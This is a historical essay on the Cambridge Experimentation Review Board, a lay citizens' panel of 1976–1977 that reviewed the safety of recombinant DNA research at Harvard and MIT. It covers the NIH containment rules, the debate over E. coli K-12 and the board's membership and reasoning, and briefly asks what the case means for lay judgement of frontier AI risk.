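# The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board (1976–1977) and whether lay panels can judge frontier risks

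## What was recombinant DNA research, and why did a city council suspend it?

The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board was a panel of residents that the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed in August 1976 to advise whether Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could safely do recombinant DNA research there. Recombinant DNA (rDNA) is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, usually so that a living cell such as a bacterium will copy the result. No member of the board did genetic research. The members heard scientists contradict one another for months, and in January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the work under stricter conditions than those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for much of it. The city council wrote the conditions into law the following month.

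Historians have since treated the episode as a model of public participation in science policy, although Leber (2025) argues in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* that they made it out to be bigger than it was. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, now raises the same question of whether people with no research training can judge a danger that researchers disagree about.

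### How a gene gets into a bacterium

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for one protein. Until the 1970s, biologists had no good way to pick one gene out of an animal's DNA and make enough of it to study. Splicing the gene into a bacterium solves this problem because the bacterium copies the gene.

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, describes the procedure. The scientist extracts DNA from two kinds of cell and cuts both samples with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that leave cut ends able to join any other end cut the same way. The scientist then mixes the samples, some pieces from one pair up with pieces from the other, and another enzyme seals the join. One of the two pieces must be a vector, a small DNA molecule that a cell will copy. The vector is typically a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria carry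 alongside their chromosome, or else the DNA of a virus. The scientist puts the joined molecule into a host cell, usually of the species that supplied the vector, then picks out the cells that hold the wanted fragment and lets them multiply. Every descendant carries the foreign DNA. By 1976 researchers had put toad and fruit fly genes into bacteria this way, and NIH thought it likely that a gene from any organism could be inserted.

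### Why the choice of host worried people

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human intestine. Laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s (Fredrickson 1991). In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Donald Fredrickson, who was director of NIH during the controversy, traces the alarm to a telephone call on 28 June 1971. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, rang Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford who was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of a monkey virus called SV40. Berg's student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether the virus's DNA would then reproduce in bacteria. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and made human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and it had already contaminated some lots of polio vaccine. Nobody knew whether it could give people cancer.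 Pollack objected to putting such material into "a bug that grows in your gut".

NIH's statement describes two main ways the research could cause harm. The foreign gene might work in its new host, so that an ordinary gut bacterium produced a toxin or a hormone. Or the bacterium might stay harmless itself but pass the DNA on. If it died inside a person, it could release the spliced DNA next to living cells, and any genes in that DNA from a cancer-causing virus might enter a human cell and join its chromosomes.

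There were also good reasons for calm. K-12 does not normally colonise the bowel, though it survives the passage through, and it may colonise people taking antibiotics more easily. NIH knew of no hazardous organism produced by the technique. It also expected that a bacterium carrying useless foreign genes would grow more slowly than its natural competitors. In its example, a newcomer that makes up 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its rival falls to one cell in a million within roughly 200 generations, which is little more than a week for a fast-growing bacterium. NIH admitted that this argument fails where the new gene helps its host, for instance by making it resistant to an antibiotic. The evidence in 1976 was too thin to say whether a bacterium could read an animal's genes correctly.

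Both sides were reasoning from general principles, and neither had proof that the research was safe or dangerous. NIH wrote that confidence in its own safety rules "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because experiments and experience had so far supplied few data. Some biologists also thought that a mistake could never be undone. In the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Robert Sinsheimer objects that vectors will escape, and that nobody will be able to halt their production as governments had halted production of the pesticide DDT.

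### The pause, Asilomar and the federal rules

The researchers had raised the matter themselves. In July 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to send an open letter to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy responded by forming a committee that included Berg, and a year after the first letter the committee published its own. The second letter asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily postpone certain experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

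In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to settle the terms on which work could resume. Sixteen journalists and four lawyers attended. The meeting concluded that most of the research should go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to try yet. No one attended from the Boston and Cambridge chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the antiwar movement. The chapter instead wrote to the participants, arguing that the public had to take part in such decisions.

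NIH then spent sixteen months turning the Asilomar conclusions into detailed rules. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists fourteen members of its advisory committee, only one of whom, a professor of public affairs from Texas, came from outside science and medicine. Fredrickson released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the press release, they were stricter than the Asilomar conclusions (NIH, 1976). The first version bound only NIH's own laboratories and those that held its grants and contracts (Congressional Research Service, 1982), so a company spending its own money could ignore it.

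Under the guidelines, NIH-funded researchers could not splice DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or from cancer viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated a moderate risk. They also could not make bacteria that carried the genes for very potent toxins, such as those of botulism and diphtheria, or deliberately release a recombinant organism into the environment. For everything else, the guidelines combined two containment scales. The P scale rated physical containment, meaning the building, its equipment and the habits of the staff. The EK scale rated biological containment, meaning how poorly the host-vector system (the K-12 bacterium and the vector inside it) would fare outside the lab.

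| Level | What the 1976 guidelines required |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with no special engineering. Staff work on open benches under standard microbiological practice, and the public may enter. |
| P2 | P1 practice, plus limited entry during experiments, a ban on pipetting by mouth, a steam steriliser in the building, and enclosed safety cabinets for steps that throw up a lot of fine spray. |
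| P3 | A laboratory behind controlled corridors, air locks or double doors, with air flowing inwards. All work in open vessels takes place inside safety cabinets. |
| P4 | A separate building or a completely isolated area with sealed walls. Staff shower on leaving and work through gloves fixed to gas-tight cabinets. The facility sterilises its wastes and decontaminates its exhaust air. |
| EK1 | Standard K-12 with existing vectors that have little ability to spread to other bacteria. |
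| EK2 | A K-12 strain, a vector or both that scientists have genetically weakened. Laboratory tests must show that a genetic marker on the vector survives outside special laboratory conditions at a frequency of no more than one in 100 million (10⁻⁸). |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments have confirmed. |

Each permitted experiment needed both a P level and an EK level, and the combination became stricter as the estimated hazard of the foreign DNA rose. Each kind of barrier was meant to catch a failure of the other. In the summer of 1976, the higher EK levels of biological containment were still largely a plan. Singer reports that even by January 1977 NIH had certified just a few EK2 systems, and nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval. For the time being, a laboratory's neighbours would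 depend a good deal on its walls and air flow.

### Harvard's laboratory

Ann Arbor, Michigan, took up the issue of recombinant DNA research before Cambridge did, as Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, but Cambridge passed the first local law. The dispute in Cambridge began with a building project. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, wanted to convert two rooms of the university's Biological Laboratories into a P3 facility, and NIH had provided $500,000. City rules required a public meeting before construction, which Harvard announced in the classified advertisements of the *Cambridge Chronicle* on 19 February 1976. The notice described a plan to "renovate" space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". It did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came.

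Harvard's faculty quarrelled over the laboratory. Ruth Hubbard, a biologist, asked whether visitors to the building might catch an infection. She and her husband George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, led the opposition. Their colleague Carroll Williams said he would move his offices out if the laboratory went in. A Harvard committee nonetheless judged that the work would be safe, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Town-Gown Relations*. Meanwhile the MIT chapter of Science for the People surveyed 150 technicians, students and others about everyday conditions in the laboratories, and drew attention to inadequate training and a lack of clean places to eat. These problems bear directly on containment, since every level of the P scale depends on staff following the rules.

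Scientists who were uneasy about the project brought the dispute to the city by inviting Barbara Ackermann, a city council member, to watch a Harvard research committee review it. On 8 June the weekly *Boston Phoenix* put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Two remarks in the article were unlikely to reassure residents. Daniel Branton, the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why anyone should talk only about Cambridge, since people came to Harvard from all over and if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". The city manager saw no reason for the city to get involved, because nobody had raised a health issue.

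### The mayor and the hearings

A secretary to Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, noticed the article, and it ended up on his desk. Vellucci knew no molecular biology, but he had fought Harvard for years and enjoyed it. He had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard because he was annoyed by the parking problems the university's commuters caused. He later said that the universities needed constant pressure because they were big and could be very helpful.

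Scheffler's account gives the impression that Vellucci found an issue that suited him and also believed in it. His political base was industrial East Cambridge, where people had long resented decisions about the siting of workplaces that ignored their health, and he strongly suspected that his own father had died of a disease from years of work in the city. He had also opposed the clearance of part of East Cambridge for a NASA headquarters that never came, and at the hearings he reminded everyone that he had predicted the project's collapse. There is some evidence that his opposition was partly for show. The head of a biotechnology company later recalled a private meeting in 1982 at which Vellucci, who wanted the firm's jobs and taxes, warned the executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing for political purposes. But by then fear of the research had ebbed and the city needed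 revenue, so the meeting may not reflect his motives in 1976.

The council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH released the guidelines. Residents packed City Hall, and high school students opened the evening with "This Land Is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The speakers included Ptashne, Hubbard, Maxine Singer of NIH and Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT. In MIT's film *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", presumably meaning terms such as P3 and EK2, because most people in the room, including him, were laypeople. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, and Berg wrote to Vellucci, hoping to prevent a ban.

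Some of Vellucci's questions were better than his reputation suggests. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities. By the guidelines' own standards, the answer had to be yes. The guidelines set the level of containment according to the experiment, without considering how many people lived nearby. P3 laboratories also vented their general exhaust air outdoors, and only P4 laboratories had to decontaminate it first. Science for the People was warning that the exhaust from Harvard's rooms would blow towards a daycare centre. Vellucci pressed the dean of the Harvard School of Public Health on how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived, and the dean said he would sympathise with the mayor's position. When a Harvard biochemist offered assurances,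 Vellucci recalled millions of dead fish in the Charles River during his boyhood, when the sewers overflowed into it.

None of this showed that the research was dangerous. The risk in Cambridge could be small even if the work would be safer elsewhere, and chemicals that kill fish are a poor guide to a bacterium that struggles to survive outside a flask. But the exchanges did shift the argument from how scientists should contain each type of experiment, the question at Asilomar, to the council's question of who lived downwind and downstream.

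### The moratorium and the city's powers

At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium and agreed to appoint a committee of citizens to look into the risks. Scheffler (2025) and Leber (2025) say the moratorium covered all rDNA work. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) says it covered only "certain kinds" of experiment, which the council identified by their classification under the NIH guidelines. The 1976 account deserves more weight because it appeared within about two months of the vote and came from a group that had campaigned on the issue and had no obvious motive to understate a victory. It also fits the dispute, which was about a P3 laboratory, not ordinary bench work. The council most likely suspended only P3 and P4 experiments, though this evidence doesn't rule out the 2025 accounts.

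At the end of September the council extended the ban for another three months, Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*. Accounts of a six-month moratorium add the two periods together. The second vote was unanimous. The citizens' board was already at work by then, and the four councillors who had lost the July vote probably saw the extension as just letting it finish.

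Public health law gave the city the power to suspend the research. Until then Cambridge had mostly put pressure on its universities through zoning and building permits, which covered buildings and parking but not laboratory experiments. Massachusetts communities also had old and very broad powers to "remove or prevent" nuisances, sources of filth and causes of sickness, or anything else that might injure the public health. The council therefore did not have to show that NIH had made a scientific error. It needed only to treat the experiments as a possible cause of sickness in the city, as it might have treated a tannery or a bad drain. The NIH guidelines did not prevent this, since they were conditions on grants and not a federal statute.

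The extent of such powers was unclear at the time, and when Boston and Somerville later wanted their own rules, their officials were unsure they had the authority. The courts settled the question only in the mid-1980s, after Arthur D. Little, a Cambridge consulting firm, sued over a city ban on transferring and storing toxic chemicals that the Department of Defense was paying it to study. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the ban. It found that federal legislation did not override stricter local health rules, that a town's health authorities had the final say over research that might harm its inhabitants, and that those authorities did not have to give reasons.

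Nobody took the council to court in 1976, and the universities waited. The legal basis shaped the question put to the new board. The council asked its members to gauge the "hazards of experimentation to the citizens of Cambridge", particularly any adverse effects on public health.

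## Who sat on the review board, and who chose them?

The council left the choice of members to James Sullivan, the city manager, who in June had seen no reason for the city to get involved. In the month after the moratorium vote, he reviewed material from the two hearings and papers sent by both sides, and on 6 August he presented his plan to the council in a letter (Sullivan 1976). He named nine residents who had agreed to serve and explained why he had rejected two other kinds of board that people had urged on him.

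### The boards Sullivan decided against

Some people wanted a board of supporters of the research, opponents of it and a few neutral citizens. Sullivan thought the two camps would become antagonists and spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He told reporters that such a board would resemble a "debating society", according to Cramer in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. The board he appointed was more or less the neutral part of this plan, and the advocates were left to make their case from outside.

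Others wanted biologists and geneticists because the experiments were so complex. Sullivan replied that the matter had reached the council only because scientists disagreed about the hazards, so it would be very hard to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds. He told the reporters that a scientific panel would be "re-inventing the wheel", presumably because NIH and its advisers had just spent more than a year on the same exercise. He also worried about letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them. Park and Thacher (1977) were blunter in *Dealing With Experts*, an article for the magazine of Science for the People. They wrote that most of the scientists on NIH's guidelines panel already used the technique or planned to, and that some of the panel's advisers had direct commercial interests in it. Park and Thacher were campaigners, but their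 first claim is not surprising, since few other people knew enough to write the rules.

Sullivan's reasoning does not clearly distinguish having a view from having a stake. A geneticist might have a firm view because the evidence supports it. A statistician from another city might have had neither a view nor a stake, but Sullivan did not consider appointing one. He based his case for residents on their independence, arguing that they could approach the subject "in an unbiased manner" and make sure that public safety always came first. He never claimed that they would follow the evidence as well as scientists would.

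Putting safety first conflicts slightly with staying neutral. At the hearings, the critics had talked about dangerous organisms escaping, while Harvard's scientists had talked about benefits such as a cure for cancer. A board instructed to put safety first therefore leans slightly towards the critics before it hears anyone. This seems reasonable for a city deciding whether its residents should bear a risk.

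### The nine members

Sullivan said he had contacted residents "from different walks of life and different parts of the Community".

| Member | Sullivan's description |
|---|---|
| Francis Comunale | Doctor; Commissioner of Health and Hospitals; chairman of the board |
| Daniel J. Hayes | Businessman; former mayor and city councillor; vice-chairman of the board |
| Mary Nicoloro | Member of the Wellington-Harrington Citizens Committee; on the board of directors of Cambridge Family and Children's Services |
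| Sister Mary Lucille Banach | Secretary to the board of directors of Sancta Maria Hospital |
| Sheldon Krimsky | Associate director of the Program in Urban, Social, and Environmental Policy at Tufts University |
| William J. LeMessurier | Structural engineer; partner in LeMessurier Associates |
| Cornelia Wheeler | Former city councillor; former chair of the Health and Hospitals Committee |
| John L. Brusch | Doctor, board-certified in infectious diseases |
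| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |

Sullivan described several members by their civic posts and left out their jobs. Park and Thacher list the occupations: two doctors, an engineer, a businessman, an academic, a nurse, a social worker, a homemaker and a saleswoman. The local news outlet Cambridge Day (2026), in an article for the fiftieth anniversary of the hearings, mentions a nun who worked as a nurse at a Catholic hospital, who must be Banach, and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. The clerk is probably the saleswoman on Park and Thacher's list, either Nicoloro or Wheeler.

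### The charge and the powers

Sullivan asked the board to consider whether recombinant DNA research "proposed to be conducted at the P3 level" might have any adverse effect on public health within the city. He then set out six tasks:

- review the NIH director's decision to release the guidelines
- review the physical and biological containment that NIH recommended, without being limited to it
- review how anyone would check that laboratories followed the safety procedures
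- review how anyone would check that the physical barriers met the rules
- review the plans for accidents, such as a fire in a laboratory
- advise the Commissioner of Health and Hospitals

This left out the P1 and P2 work already under way at both universities. Science for the People complained at the time that the council's moratorium had the same gap. It argued that NIH ranked experiments by whether the DNA came from "higher" or "lower" organisms, and that nobody had tested whether this ranking matched the danger. If it didn't, the supposedly milder experiments might put residents at greater risk, because they had almost no physical barriers around them. The reasoning was sound, but nobody had evidence that the ranking was wrong either. Sullivan's permission to look beyond NIH's methods gave the board some room to address this gap, and some of its eventual conditions applied beyond the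 P3 laboratories.

He also left out the benefits of the research, its ethics and who would profit from it. Park and Thacher thought these were the central questions, though they conceded that it would have been "bizarre" for the board to take them up on its own initiative. The narrow charge probably made the job easier for people without scientific training. Three of the six tasks concern whether staff follow rules, whether someone checks, and what happens if the building catches fire, and people can ask good questions about these without knowing genetics.

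The main question was worded severely, however, since hardly anyone could honestly swear that an experiment will not have "any" adverse effect. After Sullivan announced the board, Mayor Vellucci compared the possible dangers of the research to an unexplained disease that had just struck members of the American Legion after a conference in Philadelphia. He said he wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" before he would vote for the research. If the board had read its charge as strictly as he did, it would have had to answer no.

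The board's powers were modest. It could hire scientific consultants and clerical help and call on city employees, but only with Sullivan's approval. Through its chairman, it could ask for reports from the biohazards committees at Harvard and MIT. It could also request the plans of P3 laboratories, take advice from officials and residents, and answer residents' questions. Sullivan's phrase throughout was "ask for and receive", and he gave the board no way to compel a reply. It probably did not need one, because the universities wanted the moratorium lifted and withholding documents would have hurt their chances.

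Sullivan separately asked the universities to invite the health commissioner to every meeting of their biohazards committees and to send him the minutes, their local safety rules and an annual report. Branton, who had been unhelpful to the *Boston Phoenix* in June, told Cramer that the commissioner was welcome at Harvard's meetings and that a citizens' committee was a proper way to decide.

### The chairman's vote

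Sullivan gave the board two months, so its advice was due at about the time the moratorium ended. The board took more than four months, and by then it had a different chairman.

Park and Thacher report that Comunale, whom they describe as the acting commissioner, gave up his vote "on grounds of possible conflict of interest". They do not name the conflict, but the letter suggests an obvious one. The board's job was to advise the Commissioner of Health and Hospitals, so Comunale would have been voting on advice to himself, which he would then have had to present to the council. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) records that the board reported to the commissioner on 21 December 1976 and the acting commissioner reported to the council on 5 January. If Comunale had voted with the board, he could hardly have given the council an independent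 opinion of its report. Sullivan also wanted him to sit in on the universities' safety committees.

Dalton records in *DNA, Eventually* that Hayes, the vice-chairman and a former mayor, was running the board by the time the council received its report in January. Park and Thacher thought Comunale's withdrawal helped keep a hierarchy from forming among the members.

Most of the confusion over how many people sat on the board arises because Comunale lost his vote. Sullivan appointed nine members, the number both Cramer and Science for the People gave in 1976. Dalton, writing after the report came out, counts eight, the number who still had a vote. Park and Thacher say the board had equal numbers of men and women, which is impossible with nine people but true of the eight without Comunale. Their own list of occupations adds up to nine, so they apparently counted him there.

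One transcription of Sullivan's letter, catalogued under City of Cambridge (1976), skips from member 3 to member 5 and omits Krimsky. Counting from that copy gives eight members, which matches the number who could vote at the end only by coincidence. Cambridge Day's figure of seven has no support in the documents from the 1970s. It may come from subtracting Comunale from the faulty list, or be a simple mistake. It is safest to say that the board had nine members at the start and that eight of them could vote at the end.

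### How lay was it?

Sullivan called his appointees "nine laymen". They were laymen in genetics, and Cambridge Day notes that none of them had done research in biology, but five had worked in health care or overseen it: Comunale, Brusch, Hughes, Banach and Wheeler. Even without Comunale, the other four made up half of the voting members.

Some members' backgrounds suited the board's questions well. Brusch, a specialist in infectious diseases, would have understood NIH's worry about people taking antibiotics. LeMessurier read building plans for a living, which was useful on a board that could request laboratory designs. Hayes and Wheeler had sat on the city council and would have known what kind of recommendation it could adopt. These are inferences from the members' jobs, and they do not show who persuaded whom in the meetings.

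The members' backgrounds affect what the Cambridge case can be evidence for. If Brusch explained the microbiology to his colleagues, the board had a trusted interpreter among its own members, one with no laboratory to defend. Nine residents chosen at random would probably not have had one. The board's performance is therefore better evidence about a carefully picked panel of civic-minded people, some with related expertise, than about the average resident.

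### How neutral was it?

Krimsky's neutrality is the most open to question. Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People. In the autumn of 1976, while the board was sitting, the group called for an immediate halt to all work that moved genes between organisms not known to exchange them naturally, which was far more than the council had suspended. The group's magazine later printed Krimsky's comments alongside Park and Thacher's article. He described the board's report as "a statement against elitism and self-regulation" and complained that scientists had made extravagant claims of safety from limited data.

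Those comments came out in the autumn of 1977, after Krimsky had sat through months of testimony, so they are weak evidence of what he thought when Sullivan picked him. He also joined the unanimous recommendation to let the P3 research go ahead, which is evidence against the idea that he was there to secure a ban, though he could still have pushed for stricter conditions.

Park and Thacher thought sympathies of this kind helped the board. They credited part of its success to the fact that some members understood political power and were actively committed to "the people's interests". In their view, people without that experience tend to defer to scientists, even when they have no connection to them. Sullivan, by contrast, wanted members with no side. The outcome in Cambridge does not settle which view is right, because the board's refusal to take NIH's assurances on trust could be due to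 members like Krimsky or to the well-informed critics who testified, whom Park and Thacher also credit.

The board may also have been biased in the other direction, because the city's dispute was partly with two very large institutions that residents might not want to harm. Scheffler quotes a claim that the mix of members kept out the "empathy factor", the worry that a ban would make the universities lose money and researchers, and that this was "never an issue". "Never" is probably too strong, since at least one member considered the researchers' convenience. When Hayes defended one of the board's extra safety conditions to Dalton, he pointed out that it would be "not much trouble to the researcher".

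The best evidence that the board was fair is that both sides praised it. On the night the council received the report, Wald and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, both told Dalton they were impressed. Meselson's praise is weaker evidence because his side had largely won. Wald still opposed the research, yet he said that the board had "exercised sober judgement". Sidney Udenfriend, an adviser to NIH on the guidelines, was more wary of lay judges. Park and Thacher quote him as fearing "brush fires" if communities got involved in deciding biohazards.

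### Appointment or a draw?

Sullivan approached people himself, without an open call for volunteers. He also wrote the charge and could veto any consultant, which gave one official a lot of control over the board. Park and Thacher liked the board he chose but warned that the method was unreliable, because it depends on the outlook of whoever holds the office. A manager who wanted the laboratory approved quickly could have chosen nine people who did business with Harvard.

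Organisers of later lay panels have often drawn their members by lot instead, but this would have caused problems for a board as small as Cambridge's. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in five in Cambridge worked or studied at Harvard or MIT. The chance that nine random residents would include none of them is 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent. The city would very probably have needed someone to rule on whose ties were too close, so an official would again have had discretion over membership. Suppose also that one adult in twenty worked in health care. Then a draw of nine would contain nobody from health care about 63 percent of the time (0.95⁹), and the board might have had no one like Brusch. A larger panel would be more likely to include a health worker, but also more likely to include someone from Harvard or MIT. Park and Thacher doubted lotteries for a different reason, that people chosen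 at random would still show the usual deference to experts.

Appointment was probably the better choice for Cambridge in 1976, because the moratorium was short and the board could only advise. Its advice also had to carry weight with a council that had split 5–4, and the two former councillors on the board could help with that. But appointment meant everyone had to take Sullivan's word that the nine members he chose were unbiased. He could have drawn up a longer list and let each camp strike the names it distrusted, as trial lawyers do with jurors.

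## How did the board learn from experts who disagreed?

The members started with a lot of reading. When Sullivan appointed them in August 1976, he gave them the NIH guidelines and "substantial material on both sides of the issue", according to his letter in the City of Cambridge records. He advised them to read it, after which Comunale would call the first meeting. The guidelines are hard for a beginner to follow because NIH wrote them for people who run laboratories, in the shorthand that Mayor Vellucci had told Harvard's scientists to avoid at the council hearing. The members had to learn this shorthand because their charge referred to "the P3 level of containment".

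### The sessions

The board met "biweekly" for more than four months, partly in public and partly behind closed doors, and heard 75 hours of testimony, according to Park and Thacher. The Harvard Crimson counts at least 35 witnesses and adds 25 hours of deliberation. "Biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks, but Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week, and the 100-hour total supports this. Over about 17 weeks, that would be about 34 meetings of roughly three hours, which is plausible for people with jobs, whereas meeting every two weeks would have meant eight or nine meetings of nearly twelve hours each.

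The average witness therefore had about two hours, enough for a prepared statement and many questions. The full 100 hours is roughly what a student might spend on one university course. Someone who had spent that long on gut bacteria could probably follow an argument about them and notice when a witness dodged a question, but would still struggle to tell whether a scientist had run an experiment properly.

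Park and Thacher say that the witnesses ranged from NIH "dignitaries" and well-known advocates of the research to laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. The technicians were a good choice because they, along with students, do much of the daily work in a laboratory. They could tell the board whether people kept the doors shut and avoided eating at the bench, and board members could weigh this evidence without knowing any genetics.

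Open sessions let residents see whether the board pressed both camps equally hard. It was presumably easier in closed sessions, with no Nobel laureate listening, for members to admit they didn't understand something.

### A court with no judge

Scheffler describes the board as a kind of citizens' court, in which the research had to be proven safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". The comparison fits because the board heard opposed camps, as a jury does, and the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to do something risky. But jurors mostly listen, whereas board members could ask their own questions and look for evidence that neither camp had offered.

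All the members also helped define which issues remained unresolved, and Park and Thacher see this as one reason the board did well. Laypeople can do this competently because someone who hears two scientists contradict each other knows the question is still open, even without knowing who is right, and can ask the next witness about it. Sharing the work also helps, since the other members might have deferred to the two doctors on the board if the doctors had drawn up the list of open questions by themselves.

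The burden of proof probably mattered more than any single piece of testimony, because there was so little evidence. Harvard's own committees had faced the same lack of evidence in June. Francis Pipkin, the associate dean who chaired the committee that approved the work, told The Harvard Crimson, in *Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab*, that "there is no evidence from which to decide" and that there was "no reason to think that it is ultra-dangerous". His committee took the lack of evidence as grounds for going ahead, while the board, which had no more evidence, started from the opposite presumption.

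If applied strictly, however, the board's standard would have blocked the research more or less permanently, because nobody could remove all reasonable doubt about experiments that had not been done, and doing them was the main way to learn whether they were safe. Since the board approved the work, its members must in practice have asked whether certain precautions would make the research safe enough. That question was easier for them because they could compare precautions without first agreeing on how large the danger was.

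Park and Thacher contrast the board with the Science Court, a proposal from the same period for scientists to hear advocates argue over disputed technical facts and then rule on them. They prefer the board because its members did not let the technical debate obscure the policy questions. A Science Court would have been better than nine residents at settling a disagreement over data. But in Cambridge most of the data were missing, so a panel of scientists in 1976 could have said little more than that tests were needed.

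Other people wanted the board to go well beyond safety. In October, while the board was still at work, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976) argued that individual scientists should not have the power to create new forms of life. It proposed that the board recommend a federal debate on the ethics of genetic engineering, and that the council vote to confine all the research to one site, such as the former biological warfare laboratory at Fort Detrick. The board eventually went some way towards recommending such a debate. In a passage of the report that Krimsky quotes, the members call for "the broadest possible dialogue" on the social and ethical implications, while treating these as outside their charge.

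### Could K-12 survive in the gut and pass on its DNA?

Much of the technical argument was about *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that carried the foreign DNA. An accident could harm a resident only if the bacterium got out of the laboratory, perhaps inside a worker who had swallowed some, and then survived in the gut. Then either the foreign gene had to do damage from inside K-12, or the DNA had to move into another bacterium or a human cell and do damage there. Supporters of the research could win the argument by showing that any one of these steps was practically impossible.

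NIH expected a strain carrying useless foreign genes to lose out to its competitors in the gut. It calculated that a strain growing 10 percent more slowly than its rival would all but vanish within roughly 200 generations, an estimate that is easy to check. If the newcomer doubles nine times while its rival doubles ten times, the ratio of newcomers to rivals halves every ten generations of the rival. In NIH's example, the newcomers start out ahead nine to one and end up behind a million to one, so the ratio must fall by a factor of nine million. That takes about 23 halvings, or 230 generations.

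A board member could have followed this reasoning with a pencil, and it is sound, but it covers only which strain wins in the long run. K-12 survives the trip through the bowel, as NIH accepted, so it spends some time among the resident bacteria even if it never settles there. If a plasmid moved from K-12 into a resident strain during that time, the weakness of K-12 would no longer protect anyone, because the foreign DNA would be in a bacterium well suited to the human gut. The competition argument would then have to be repeated for the new host, and it would depend entirely on whether the foreign gene slowed that host down.

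NIH had conceded two exceptions, people on antibiotics and genes that help the bacterium carrying them, and these could easily occur together. Laboratories often used plasmids with an antibiotic-resistance gene so that the drug would kill every cell that had not taken up the plasmid. Such a bacterium could live much more easily in a laboratory worker taking the same drug for an infection than in a healthy colleague. This did not make an epidemic likely, since the rest of the foreign DNA would still have to be harmful, but the claim that "K-12 cannot live in people" was too strong.

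The supporters could also point out that nothing had gone wrong so far. In a March 1977 talk printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), Maxine Singer of NIH said there was no sign that any experiment had produced a hazardous organism. Apart from some work with antibiotic resistance and toxins, she said, scientists did not know that the technique could produce one. But she added that they could not accurately describe the probability or nature of the suspected hazards, and she thought this lack of knowledge was why the public heard such different opinions from scientists.

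A clean record from a small number of experiments can't rule out rare dangers. Suppose one experiment in a hundred produced a dangerous organism. A run of 300 experiments would still come out clean about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So 300 clean experiments would be decent evidence that the rate was below one in a hundred, but almost no evidence about whether it was one in ten thousand. Illness could also take years to appear, and Krimsky says the board recognised that the research might release agents with such long latency periods. If the danger was cancer, as in the original worry about SV40, the good health of laboratory workers in 1976 was very weak evidence of safety.

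The board never settled what K-12 would do in the gut, and testimony could not have settled it. *One city's concern*, a newspaper article from February 1977, reported the board's conclusion that neither the risks nor the advantages of the experiments were properly known. The board recommended that every P3 experiment use a host-vector system of at least EK2, meaning a genetically weakened version of K-12 or its vector, so that K-12's behavior in the gut would matter less.

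EK2 allowed a marker on the vector to survive at a rate of no more than one in 100 million, a limit that ordinary K-12 did not have. A dense culture of *E. coli* contains about a billion cells per millilitre, so a worker who swallowed a thousandth of a millilitre would take in about a million. By a rough calculation, the chance under EK2 that even one cell's marker survived would be at most about one in a hundred. EK2 therefore made small accidents very unlikely to matter, but it did not make large spills harmless, since the same limit allows 10,000 survivors from a litre poured down a drain.

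Hayes told Dalton that this requirement came from a University of Michigan study, which had proposed it for every level of laboratory from P1 to P4, and that Michigan's regents had limited it to P3 and P4 to save money. The board also took its other extra conditions from groups that had already studied the research. This counts slightly against the idea that a lay panel worked out a technical answer for itself. But choosing well among the experts' proposals is most of what anyone could ask of such a panel, and the members found one that would help whichever camp was right about K-12.

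### Deciding which claims to trust

Krimsky gives the fullest account of how the members judged what they heard. In his comments alongside Park and Thacher's article, he says that in place of hard data, the proponents offered assumptions made in advance, analogies, deductions from evolutionary theory and wild extrapolation from a few results. He adds that some members felt that test results obtained under ideal conditions might not hold up in actual experiments.

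The argument that K-12 would lose the competition in the gut is a good example of a deduction from evolutionary theory, although Krimsky does not single it out. The remark about ideal conditions applies most directly to EK2, whose survival limit rested on laboratory tests alone. The board could not ask for EK3, which required tests in animals, because nobody had such a system yet. It did ask for monitoring to detect escaping vectors, which makes sense if you suspect that a laboratory test is too optimistic.

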